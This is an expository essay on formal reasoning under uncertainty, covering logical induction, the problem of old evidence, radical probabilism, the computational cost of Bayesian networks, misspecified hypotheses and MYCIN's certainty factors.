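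Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a prior of 0.1 and has not yet worked out what it implies for the precession of Mercury's orbit. He thinks that if the theory is true, the probability that it implies the observed figure is 0.5. If it is false, he puts the probability at only 0.05, since a false theory would match the figure only by luck. When he learns that the theory does imply the figure, his credence in it rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 0.53.

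The constraint doesn't force him to choose such numbers, so Garber shows that old evidence can support a theory but not that it must. Later writers extended his approach to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* calls these extensions either unsound or under-motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem, and that Bayesians don't need one. Garber's approach is certainly incomplete, because physicists today already know both the fact about Mercury and Einstein's derivation, so neither can raise their credence in relativity, yet they would still cite Mercury as evidence for it. His idea works better as an account of what happened to Einstein that November, because it allows a scientist to learn from a calculation.

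### A market in sentences

Logical induction is an algorithm that gives a credence to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and keeps revising these credences as it does more computing. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the price of the share is the algorithm's credence in the sentence. Every day goes as follows:

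1. A theorem-proving program adds some new theorems to a growing list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each trader produces a rule for how many shares of which sentences it will buy or sell, depending on the prices. A trader is itself an algorithm, and the time it takes to write its rule can grow only as fast as some power of n, such as n² or n³.
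3. The main algorithm looks at the rules and sets the day's prices.
4. The traders buy and sell at those prices.

The prices must meet the logical induction criterion, under which no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by propositional logic, with that day's list of theorems. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above.

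Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 pence forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The theorem-prover proves the sentence on day 10. The trader's possible loss is greatest on day 9, when it has spent £4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth £1 and the trader's profit grows by 50 pence a day without limit, so the market fails the criterion.

A trader can profit without an opinion about whether a particular sentence is true. Suppose the theorem-prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true but never settles which. A trader that buys ten shares of the first at 20 pence and ten of the second at 30 pence spends £5 on holdings worth at least £10. If it could do this every day, it would exploit the market, so the two prices must eventually add up to at least £1.

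The traders react to the prices, so it isn't obvious that any prices can satisfy the criterion. The algorithm first gives each trader a budget to limit its losses. It then merges the traders into one big trader, adding more of them each day and giving those further down the list smaller fixed shares. The day's prices can be found by imagining an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the big trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell. The traders' rules have to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a small change in the order. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer then guarantees that some prices are left unchanged by the adjustment. At those prices the big trader buys only what already costs £1 and sells only what already costs nothing, so it can't gain.

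The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the big trader can gain at most £(1/2)ⁿ on day n, so its total gain never exceeds £1. No single trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk, because the big trader would receive a fixed fraction of those profits and eventually gain more than £1.

Continuity also resolves the paradox of a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 pence. If traders could buy it whenever the price was below 50 pence and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable. With continuous rules, the price settles very close to 50 pence.

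### What the market learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from this one criterion, mostly by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 pence and rose above 60 pence infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make at least 20 pence each time. The limiting prices also obey the axioms of probability, with theorems at £1 and their negations at £0.

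These results concern the end of an infinite process, and a much simpler program could also eventually get every theorem right by starting every sentence at 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turned up. Unlike that program, the market also learns patterns among theorems before it has the proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run as its input grows. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". Each of these sentences is a theorem, because running the program proves it, but the proof may take millions of days. If the price of the nth sentence on day n were below 90 pence infinitely often, a trader could buy one such share, wait for the proof, collect the £1 and repeat. So from some day on, the market prices the nth sentence near £1 by day n, long before the program has finished running.

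Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas faster than Hardy could prove them. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy would have been foolish to wait for a proof before believing the next formula.

When there is no pattern an efficient trader could find, the market's prices come to match frequencies. If nobody can predict certain very distant digits of π in the time available, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 pence for the later digits in the series, and stays near there until the computation is done. Hacking's rules permitted this answer but could not single it out. The market's estimates also come to treat its own later prices as reliable. Roughly, given that a sentence's later price will be above 95 pence, the market's estimate of the sentence's probability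 is at least 0.95.

The market's prices don't satisfy an attractive property called the Gaifman condition, so the market may confirm more and more instances of a general law of arithmetic without ever approaching certainty about the law. No computable method could satisfy the condition and also have coherent credences in the limit. Mercier and colleagues trace this conflict to Alfred Tarski's proof that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth.

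### No guarantee by any given day

The published algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to use in practice. It simulates a growing number of traders and finds the prices by trying one candidate list after another. "Logical Induction", the paper that introduced the algorithm, describes its running time as abysmal.

The deeper limit is that no program can calculate how long a theorem's price will take to approach £1, however fast the computer. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any price below £1, a deadline after which the theorem's price would always stay above that level. You could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price against its deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, you will find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below £1 and miss a deadline. But no program can decide for every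 sentence of arithmetic whether it is a theorem, so the supposed program cannot exist.

The criterion doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day either. A market could still meet it if the first million days of prices were nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. The theorems therefore give an agent that has to act today no assurance that today's credences are any good. The agent also can't direct the algorithm's computing power to the question it needs to answer, such as the value of a digit of π it has bet on.

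The theory remains the most complete of its kind. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one answer to a problem about programs that play games against each other and can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed limit on proof length, that the other will cooperate too. If the proof is one step too long, such a program acts as if there were no proof, whereas a credence can rise gradually while the search goes on. The theory shows that non-trivial credences about mathematics can be both computable and, in a precise sense, rational, which was previously in doubt.

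### Whether to give up logic

In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Abram Demski considers a more drastic response. No computable probability distribution can be coherent with predicate logic once the language is rich enough, so he reasons that any agent we could build must give some probability to logically impossible situations. He had hoped that a series of distributions that become more coherent over time, as in logical induction, would be enough.

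He worries that an agent may not want to keep such a method. Logical induction doesn't change its credences by conditionalizing on each new theorem. An agent that judges its options by its present credences will expect to do best by conditionalizing, so if it can rewrite its own program, it will be inclined to replace logical induction with Bayes' rule.

But an agent that conditionalizes on proofs can be manipulated by anyone who chooses which proofs it sees. Suppose its credence in some unsettled statement A is 0.5. A troll finds a theorem B that the agent has not proved and to which it assigns a probability of 0.5 given A. Since B is a theorem, so is "if A, then B", and the troll proves this weaker statement to the agent. The agent rules out the cases in which A is true and B is false, which had a probability of 0.25, so its credence in A falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The troll then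 finds another theorem, C, to which the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 given not A, and proves "if not A, then C". The agent rules out half of the cases in which A is false, and its credence in A returns to 0.5. The troll can stop at either point or start again. If the agent had learned B itself, and had considered B independent of A, its credence in A would not have changed.

Demski argues that the agent can't allow for how the troll selects the proofs, the way a juror can allow for how a lawyer selects the evidence, because it has in effect ruled out from the start that anyone could keep finding proofs like these. However long the troll keeps finding them, the agent sees an incredible run of luck and can't learn otherwise. Demski hasn't proved that every method of conditionalizing on proofs has this weakness, but he is pessimistic about finding one that doesn't.

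These difficulties suggest an argument against using logic to represent beliefs. A statement in predicate logic has infinitely many consequences, so an agent could never finish working out how much to believe it. Perhaps a rational agent should have credences only about models that it can run.

Demski takes the argument seriously but rejects its conclusion, mainly because he doubts the change would help. For example, an agent might predict its observations with a handful of computable models and search for better ones in the background. Bayes' rule can shift probability among the models the agent already has, but it can't add a new one, so the same conflict might come back. Demski also values logic for the structure it gives to questions such as how an agent should reason about itself, and he suspects other formalisms would hide the difficulties without solving them.

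The bet on π strengthens his case. Giving up predicate logic would remove the questions that no computation can settle, but not the bettor's question, because a program that computes the digit is certain to finish. An agent restricted to models it can run would still have to decide what to believe about the digit before the program finished.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

In a later essay, *Radical Probabilism*, Demski takes the other side of the conflict and questions whether rational agents have to conditionalize. The title is Jeffrey's name for his philosophy, which drops even the requirement of Jeffrey's rule that conditional credences stay fixed. It requires an agent's credences to be coherent at any one time but allows them to change without any new observation. Jeffrey seems to have arrived at this view without thinking about mathematics. This astonishes Demski, who considers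 logical uncertainty the only good reason to be interested in the view. Someone who spends an hour on a calculation ends up with different credences without having observed anything new about the world.

An agent who doesn't know how a calculation will come out can't have a plan for a bookmaker to exploit, so the betting argument for conditionalization doesn't show that she is irrational.

Demski thinks bets still constrain how an agent's credences change over the long run. Her credence in a statement mustn't rise and fall forever, or a bookmaker could profit by trading against the swings, as in the proof that prices converge. Her present credence must also equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the bettor on π expects the calculation to leave her with a credence of 1 with probability 0.1 and a credence of 0 with probability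 0.9, so her credence now should be 0.1.

Conditionalization alone doesn't guarantee the first of these properties. Demski imagines an agent who considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time. She starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, but the coin is fair. Whenever heads are one ahead of tails, her credence in the second hypothesis is 2/3, and when they are four ahead it is about 0.94. With a fair coin, heads and tails keep overtaking each other forever, so her credences never settle, even though she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. A defender of Bayes' rule can add the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but Demski's imaginary Jeffrey then describes a stranger coin for which the new prior also fails.

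Radical probabilism doesn't explain where good changes in belief come from. Demski's agent trusts the results of her own further thinking but wouldn't trust the beliefs she'd have after taking a psychedelic pill, and coherence alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Logical induction does explain this in detail, since each price change results from proofs and from traders that have tried to profit from them.

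### Traders as partial theories

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2024 for giving models of the world degrees of truth, proposed in 2026 to use logical induction as a starting point for a formal theory of science. Bayesian hypotheses are usually assumed to be all present from the beginning, to exclude each other, and to predict every observation. But most scientific theories haven't been thought of yet, theories need not exclude each other, and a theory can make no prediction about nearly all observations. One reader of Ngo's proposal pointed out, for example, that the law of conservation of energy has nothing to do with the half-life of tritium. The traders in logical induction resemble theories in these respects. A trader can bet on only the few sentences it has a method for, and many traders can do well at the same time in different fields.

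Ngo acknowledges that old evidence is a weak point of the comparison. A trader makes money only on bets placed after it enters the market, so a new trader would get nothing for explaining Mercury's orbit. Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones, instead counts old and new evidence equally. Scientists give some credit for explaining old evidence, but more for successful predictions, since it is easy to design a theory to fit known facts. Ngo also wants new traders to inherit some credit from the ones they improve on, as a repaired theory does, and suggests letting traders invest in each other.

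A trader's wealth may not be a good measure of how true the theory behind it is. Ngo himself notes that if a rich trader divided its money among a hundred slight variants, each would be nearly as accurate as the original but only a hundredth as rich. A reader who knew the details of the algorithm raised a more technical objection. The proof works for any order in which the algorithm lists the traders, and the order determines how much weight each one gets, so the weights don't reflect anyone's judgement of which theories are promising. The algorithm also never eliminates a trader.

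This objection is mostly right, although a trader's past gains do increase the amount it can lose on its next bet. The algorithm runs each trader with every possible budget at once (£1, £2, £3 and so on), giving less weight to the larger budgets. When the £1 copy of a bad trader has lost its money, the copies with larger budgets keep trading. Wealth in the published algorithm serves to limit losses, and reading it as degree of truth would require a different algorithm. The reader mentioned a related design in which hypotheses that run out of money drop out.

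### Why deduction has to stay

Under each of these proposals, an agent that uses probability still needs deduction. Hacking's rules apply when the agent knows that one statement implies another, and Garber's physicist has to derive the figure for Mercury before he can conditionalize on having done so. In logical induction, the theorem-prover is a separate input. Without it, traders could still profit from violations of propositional logic, such as prices of 70 pence for both a sentence and its negation. But the market treats an equation such as "1 + 1 = 2" as a single unit, so without a proof nothing would ever force its price towards £1, and the price might settle permanently at 30 pence.

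Logical uncertainty counts against the exclusive claim, since a bounded agent needs proofs to correct its credences. The extension claim is also of limited use to such an agent, because the rules that Cox and Jaynes derived assume that all the deduction has already been done. The chess player with a minute left on her clock can properly be 70% confident that she has a forced win, but no one has yet proved that 70% is the right confidence given how long she has had to think.

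## The cost of exact probabilities and the problem of missing hypotheses

An agent that reasons with probabilities can run out of memory as well as time. Suppose a delivery robot keeps track of 30 doors, each locked or unlocked. The doors have 2³⁰ possible combinations of states, and a complete probability distribution needs a number for every combination. Because the numbers add up to 1, the last follows from the others, so the robot has to store 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823. *The Bayesian Network Representation* points out that no human expert could supply so many numbers either, and that most would be tiny probabilities of combinations nobody ever thinks about.

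### How independence saves numbers

If the 30 locks were independent, 30 numbers would be enough, because the robot could multiply them. Real variables usually affect each other, but each tends to depend directly on only a few others. A Bayesian network uses this fact in a diagram where arrows run to each variable from the ones that directly influence it, called its parents. Following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

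The standard example has five variables. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, another chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, credits it to Judea Pearl. A burglary or a minor earthquake can set off the alarm at your house, and two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to ring you at work if they hear it. Burglary and earthquake have no parents, so they need one number each. The alarm needs four, one for each combination of burglary and earthquake. Each neighbour's call depends only on the alarm, so it needs two. That makes ten numbers, compared with 2⁵ − 1 = 31 for the complete distribution.

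The ten numbers still determine the probability of every combination, which is the product of one entry from each table. For example, the probability that there is no burglary or earthquake but the alarm sounds and both neighbours ring is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.0006.

The saving comes from conditional independence. A call from John normally makes a call from Mary more likely, because it suggests that the alarm is sounding. But if you know whether the alarm is sounding, his call doesn't change the probability of hers, so her table can leave it out. With 30 variables and at most five parents each, no table needs more than 2⁵ = 32 numbers, and the whole network needs at most 960. The saving disappears if every variable depends directly on all the others, and it can also disappear if the designer adds the variables in a bad order. In the alarm example, starting with the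 phone calls and working back to their causes can require all 31 numbers.

### Calculating with the network

Storing a network is easier than computing probabilities from it. To find the probability of a burglary when both neighbours have rung, the robot must add up the probabilities of the cases in which the alarm did or didn't sound and there was or wasn't an earthquake. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the tables if at most one path connects any two variables, as in the alarm example, but it can grow exponentially if several paths connect them.

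Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves all of those problems quickly. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a network can encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a given formula of propositional logic is true for some choice of which basic statements are true and which are false. In this network, a fair coin decides whether each basic statement is true, and a final variable is true exactly when the formula is. This variable has a probability above 0 only if the formula is satisfiable.

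Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard too. An agent can keep its error to at most 0.5 by always answering 0.5, but according to *Probabilistic Inference*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, guaranteeing any smaller error for every network is NP-hard.

Estimating a probability even roughly can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable. In one example, a hidden machine tosses a coin and then 110 more. If the first coin lands heads, a lamp lights exactly when the next 100 tosses, read as "true" and "false", satisfy a certain formula. If the first coin lands tails, the lamp lights only when all 110 other coins land heads. When the lamp lights and the formula has no solution, the first coin must have landed tails. When the lamp lights and the formula has at least one solution, the first coin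 is at least 1,024 times as likely to have landed heads as tails. Anyone who sees the lamp light and can estimate the probability of heads to within 0.49 can therefore tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

Simulating the machine and keeping only the runs that fit the evidence, as with Edward's DNA test, doesn't help here because the lamp might light less than once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs. This method can work well with ordinary evidence. In one of Russell and Norvig's examples, a sprinkler was on for 27 of 100 simulated days, and it rained on eight of those 27, so the estimated probability of rain when the sprinkler is on is 0.296. The true value is 0.3. But the share of usable runs falls exponentially as the number of pieces of evidence grows.

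In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast randomized approximation for networks in which no variable's probability changes too drastically with the values of its parents. It does not cover the lamp, whose probability jumps between 0 and 1. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of near-certainty. These are worst-case results, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) stresses that the amount of computation depends on the network's structure, so anyone who models an agent as Bayesian should ask whether the agent's problems have a structure that makes inference tractable.

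### What deduction costs

Exact reasoning in logic is also hard to compute. An argument is valid exactly when its premises and the negation of its conclusion are not satisfiable together, so checking arguments in propositional logic means solving satisfiability, the same problem that makes exact inference in Bayesian networks hard. Predicate logic is harder still, since no algorithm can decide for every argument whether it is valid. *Efficient Reasoning*, a survey by Greiner, Darken and Santoso, finds that in both logical and probabilistic reasoning, a system that always gives correct and precise answers can become slow, or unable to answer at all, as its language becomes more expressive.

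But probabilistic reasoning often takes more computation than logical reasoning. Finding a solution to a formula built from "and" and "or", without "not", is trivial, because making every basic statement true always works. But if fair coins decide whether each basic statement is true, finding the formula's probability requires counting all its solutions. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves that exact counting is intractable even for very restricted formulas of this kind, and that approximate counting is also intractable in most of the restricted cases it studies. The paper shows the same contrast for rules such as "if A and B, then C", where deduction takes time proportional to the length of the rules.

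A robot can use logical reasoning to reduce the computation that probabilistic reasoning requires. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty et al. argue that the only type of approximate counting provably easier than exact counting is one whose estimates are very likely to be within a chosen factor of the right answer. To compute these estimates, a program needs a fast way to solve satisfiability problems, which is a task for a logic program.

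### A rover that must learn its probabilities

The philosopher John Pollock, in *The Need for an Epistemology*, imagines a Mars rover after a rock fall has disabled its solar panels and radio. It must get back to its lander on battery power before dark. It has learned to recognize soft sand by colour and texture, but the light is failing. A sandstorm is also coming, and the lander may have moved to a canyon for shelter. If the rover goes to the wrong place, it won't have enough power to correct the mistake.

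Pollock thinks at least 300 variables would be relevant in any realistic environment. A complete distribution over them needs about 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or roughly 10⁹⁰. He puts the number of elementary particles in the universe at 10⁷⁸, so a network that had to record only one in a trillion of the distribution's numbers would still need one for every particle.

This doesn't show that networks fail, because a network of 300 variables with at most five parents each needs no more than 9,600 numbers. Pollock therefore describes a problem that he thinks no network of manageable size can represent. There are 300 blocks on a table, half of them greasy, and you don't know which. Each block has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it, and you get 300 pushes in total. Each push costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only 10% of the time with a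 greasy one. Between pushes you may pay $1 to look at the table. People see at once that they should push each button once and never look. A first push on a block earns $53 on average, while a second push on a block known to be greasy would earn only $8 and use up one of the 300 pushes.

An arrow from a block's greasiness to its position is enough to link the two, because Bayes' rule handles the inference in the other direction. Pollock is therefore mistaken when he argues that the network would need arrows in a circle because grease affects whether a block stays on the table and seeing it still there affects the probability that it is greasy. Exactly half of the 300 blocks are greasy, so each block's greasiness does depend on the others', but a designer can add variables that keep a running count of the greasy blocks. Each block's greasiness then depends only on the count so far, and fewer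 than 50,000 numbers are enough to specify the probabilities for all 300 blocks. Finding the best plan from such a network may still be hard.

Pollock's argument about learning is stronger. In a new place almost anything might be relevant, and the rover has to discover which variables matter, so no designer can give it the right network in advance. Its knowledge of probabilities will always be what he calls "thin", with far more missing than known. He proposes that the rover observe frequencies and apply them to each new case. Suppose it has learned that 95% of sand with a certain reddish colour is soft. When it meets a patch of that colour, it provisionally assigns a probability of 0.95 to the patch being soft. If it also knows that only 60% of sand with both the patch's colour and its texture is soft, it uses 0.6 instead, because that figure takes account of more information.

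A Bayesian who knew the same frequencies would also use 0.6. The two approaches differ when some frequencies are unknown. Suppose the rover knows that 95% of reddish sand is soft and that 40% of grainy sand is, but has no figure for sand that is both. The axioms of probability allow that figure to be anything from 0 to 1, and under Pollock's rules the two provisional conclusions cancel each other. A designer could add an assumption that yields a number, but it might be better for the rover to test the sand with one wheel.

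Pollock also criticizes deduction for the computation it requires. A planner that reasons in predicate logic may search for threats forever if it tries to prove that nothing will interfere with its plan. He would let the rover assume that the threats it has found are the only ones, and revise the plan if it discovers another. His argument about probabilities rules out storing a complete distribution as an explicit list, but still allows coherence as a standard for the few probabilities the rover has.

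### When every hypothesis is false

An agent with enough memory and time can still go wrong if none of her hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. She gives each a prior of 0.5, and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. A head is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and a tail is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as probable. Each pair of one head and one tail therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.375 × 3.5 = 1.3125. After fifty such pairs, the odds have risen from even to 1.3125⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis.

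She has applied Bayes' rule perfectly, but she is now more than 99.999% sure that the coin lands heads 30% of the time, and she will pay almost 70 pence for a £1 ticket on tails that is worth 50 pence. The evidence keeps favouring this false hypothesis because it is closer to the truth than her other one. Demski's agent, who considered one third and two thirds, wavered forever because the truth lay halfway between her hypotheses.

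The odds compare the two hypotheses only with each other. If the coin landed heads 30% of the time, the probability of at least 50 heads in 100 tosses would be about one in 45,000. An agent who calculates this has a good reason to look for a third hypothesis, but Bayes' rule doesn't require her to calculate it. If she had assigned a prior of one in a million to the coin being fair, that probability would have risen to about 1% after these 100 tosses, and to about 99% after another 100 with the same result.

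MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, by Demski and Garrabrant, describes what an agent can still count on when none of her hypotheses is true. Her prior for the 30% hypothesis, the best she had, was a half, so the probability she gave in advance to the whole series of tosses was at least half of what that hypothesis gave it, however long the series. But her best hypothesis may be bad, her probabilities may not match frequencies, and she may be wrong about what causes what.

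Demski and Garrabrant think that embedded agents like Emmy face this problem all the time, because a complete model of the world would have to include the model itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) likewise treats an agent as simulated by its environment, which therefore always has more capacity than the agent. An agent smaller than its environment can still have the true hypothesis. It might know the correct laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, but be unable to work out most of their consequences. Its problem would then be the logical uncertainty that logical induction addresses.

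Sometimes, though, an agent cannot state the truth even in principle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to draw a map of a road that is still being built. The builders will read her map and make the road differ from it, so any map she draws will be wrong.

### Possibilities nobody listed

Chapman makes the same point with a more everyday example in *The probability of green cheese*. Like the automated taxi on its way to the airport, someone crossing a river in a rowboat cannot list everything that might go wrong, from a missing oar to electric eels. The obvious remedy is to add "something else happens" to the list and give it a probability. Russell and Norvig do this in medical networks, where an extra cause of fever stands for all the causes the designer left out.

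The remedy works well if experience shows how often something else happens, as Chapman accepts for someone who rows regularly. It works less well for learning. To update on new evidence, an agent needs the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" is too vague to supply one. The woman with two hypotheses about the coin could have added "some other bias" and spread her credence over every possible value. But this would not have helped her if the tosses had alternated between heads and tails, because she would still have assumed they were independent.

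In Chapman's main example, an astronomer points a telescope at a small lunar crater, and the software reports green cheese with a probability of 0.9837. She doesn't believe it, and thinks a cleaner may have dropped a crumb on a lens. Then she remembers that it is April Fools' Day and suspects her colleagues. Finally, she recalls a radio interview in which the Chinese space agency promised a "special surprise", and wonders whether someone has really scattered cheese on the moon. Bayes' rule can compare these explanations after she has thought of them, but neither it nor deduction produces them. A logician who rules out the crumb and concludes that it was the prank depends just as much on the list of explanations being complete. Chapman recommends checking the conclusions of probabilistic reasoning against reality, which is good advice for deduction too.

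### Whether an unreachable ideal is useful

A Bayesian can reply that an ideal doesn't have to be practical, and that reasoning works to the extent that it approximates the ideal. Ngo rejects this view in *Against strong bayesianism*. He objects to the belief that an ideal Bayesian reasoner is a good guide to how limited agents think or should think. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

His first argument uses Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up all its responses in an enormous table. Suppose the table contains the best possible action for everything the machine could observe in the next million years. Blockhead would behave perfectly, but we couldn't learn anything about thinking by studying it, because it doesn't think. Ngo argues that the ideal Bayesian is similar, because it has to simulate every possible universe to be sure that its hypotheses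 include the true one, and this is a different kind of activity from reasoning with limited resources.

The second argument is a dialogue in which Alice asks Bob how to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should consider every sceptical hypothesis, including evil demons, whether she should calculate her credences to more decimal places, and whether she should stop making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from doing so. Bob says no each time and tells her to use common sense. Ngo concludes that Bob's answers rely mostly on common sense, and that each piece of Bayesian advice should be judged on its own merits.

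One reader of the essay replied with the example of the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine with the greatest possible efficiency. Nobody can build one, but a good engine designer knows its equations. Another reader described a spelling checker at a large company. He noticed that its scattered code amounted to multiplying a prior by the weight of the evidence, except that two exponents that should have been equal were different. He then found that the company had tested the program partly on the data used to tune it. After his team corrected this, the program performed better. Any statistician would recognize the error, but he found it because he knew what the ideal calculation looked like.

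The defence needs a way to grade approximations, and closeness to the exact posterior is not always a good measure. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that an agent's losses depend on how its approximation interacts with the real data and with its goals. In the coin example, a careless agent with the same two hypotheses might end up with credences of 0.6 in the 30% hypothesis and 0.4 in the 80% one. Her probability of heads is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is the coin's true probability. The agent who calculated correctly gives heads a probability of about 0.3 and has a larger expected error.

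If the hypotheses do include the truth, the exact posterior is a much better standard. In the cave with the pits, an explorer who estimates the danger of Middle at 0.6 instead of 0.86 makes a measurable mistake, though a harmless one if she still avoids that square. Ngo is right that the ideal gives little guidance on which hypotheses to consider or how long to think, but it can still serve as a standard for judging answers. Steinberger drew the same distinction between guiding reasoning and evaluating it in defence of logic.

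### Simple rules and affordable approximations

Sometimes an agent with limited computing time can guarantee no better result than she would get by ignoring the evidence. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies an agent who knows how the world produces her evidence but has no table of probabilities for it. Suppose the woman with the umbrella scores 10 for a dry walk without it, 9 for any walk with it and 6 for a soaking. If she always takes the umbrella, she gets at least 90% of the best expected score, whatever the evidence. Liu's theorem implies that no fast deterministic method can guarantee her more than 90% after every possible piece of evidence, for every process that might produce it, unless all NP problems have fast solutions. The 90% figure depends on where her scale starts, but a limit of this kind exists whenever no single action is best in every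 state.

The theorem shows that a crude fixed rule can have the best guarantee available to an agent who knows nothing helpful about how her evidence is produced. This doesn't mean that she should ignore the clouds, because the theorem covers processes as contrived as the lamp, and clouds are easier to interpret. Other simple rules use a little of the evidence. Take The Best, for example, compares two options on the most reliable cue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016) shows how a learner might build such rules by an approximately Bayesian method that proposes models, simulates data from them and keeps the ones that pass a comparison with real observations.

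An agent can also choose how precisely to calculate, and do more computation when more is at stake. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes such systems. An agent can also do most of the computation in advance. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that a system trained on many related learning problems can come close to optimal learning even where exact Bayesian inference is intractable.

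Liu also proves that sampling is enough if the agent accepts a small chance of doing badly and her evidence can take only a limited number of forms. The agent can then simulate the process many times, record which states of the world accompany each form of evidence, and choose the action that did best on average. This gets her as close to the optimum as she likes, but not exactly to it. A robot whose sensor has 20 possible readings could use this method. Even a crude camera with 300 on-or-off sensors has 2³⁰⁰ possible images, so a robot using one would first have to reduce each image to a few features, such as the colour and texture of the sand. The guarantee would then apply only to the best decision that those features allow.

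## Other formal ways to reason under uncertainty

AI researchers had objections to probability long before anyone proved how hard exact inference can be. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted machines to reason in predicate logic, considered attaching a probability to every sentence in a machine's memory. They objected that people don't ordinarily have the information needed to choose the numbers, and they saw no clear way to give sentences with "all" and "some" numbers that match people's actual confidence. They still expected that machines would eventually have to make statements about the probabilities of events.

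One of McCarthy and Hayes's examples was a man who looks up a friend's telephone number and dials it. The call will normally succeed, but someone may have torn out the page, the telephone system may be down, or the friend may have fallen ill, and no list of exceptions is complete. They suggested that a machine should conclude that the call will probably succeed if such calls normally do and nothing it knows contradicts this. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

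The exclusive claim is false if a method like this can do something for an embodied agent that probability can't. But some apparent rivals are probability in another notation, and others contain probability as a special case.

### Certainty factors and Cheeseman's defence

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections using rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how MYCIN's designers first tried to weight the rules with Bayes' rule but gradually rejected a purely probabilistic interpretation of the weights. They instead gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 representing how much the evidence should change one's belief in the hypothesis.

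*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) shows how the factors combine in a version of the burglar alarm example. Dr. Watson, a practical joker, calls Mr. Holmes to say that Holmes's alarm is sounding. His call supports "the alarm is sounding" with a factor of 0.5. A call from the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons supports it with a factor of 0.9. Together, the two calls support it with a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The alarm supports a burglary with a factor of 0.99, so the two calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

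Now suppose Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news makes it more likely that the alarm is sounding, so the rule from alarm to burglary makes a burglary more likely too. But the earthquake would explain the alarm, so Holmes should think a burglary less likely. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't help, because the rule would apply even if nobody had called, in which case the news should make no difference. Deduction avoids this difficulty because if two lines are parallel, they never meet, however one learned that they are parallel and whatever else one knows. Heckerman argues that MYCIN's designers wrongly expected uncertain rules to be equally independent of how a premise was learned and what else is known. The same mistake makes the program overcount evidence, for example when radio, television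 and newspaper reports of a disaster all come from a single source.

One problem with MYCIN's original definition is that a program that ranks diseases by certainty factor could put them in the wrong order. When evidence favours a hypothesis, the certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. J. Barclay Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, considers evidence that raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. The evidence removes half the doubt about the first and three quarters of the doubt about the second, so the less probable hypothesis gets the higher factor (0.75 against 0.5).

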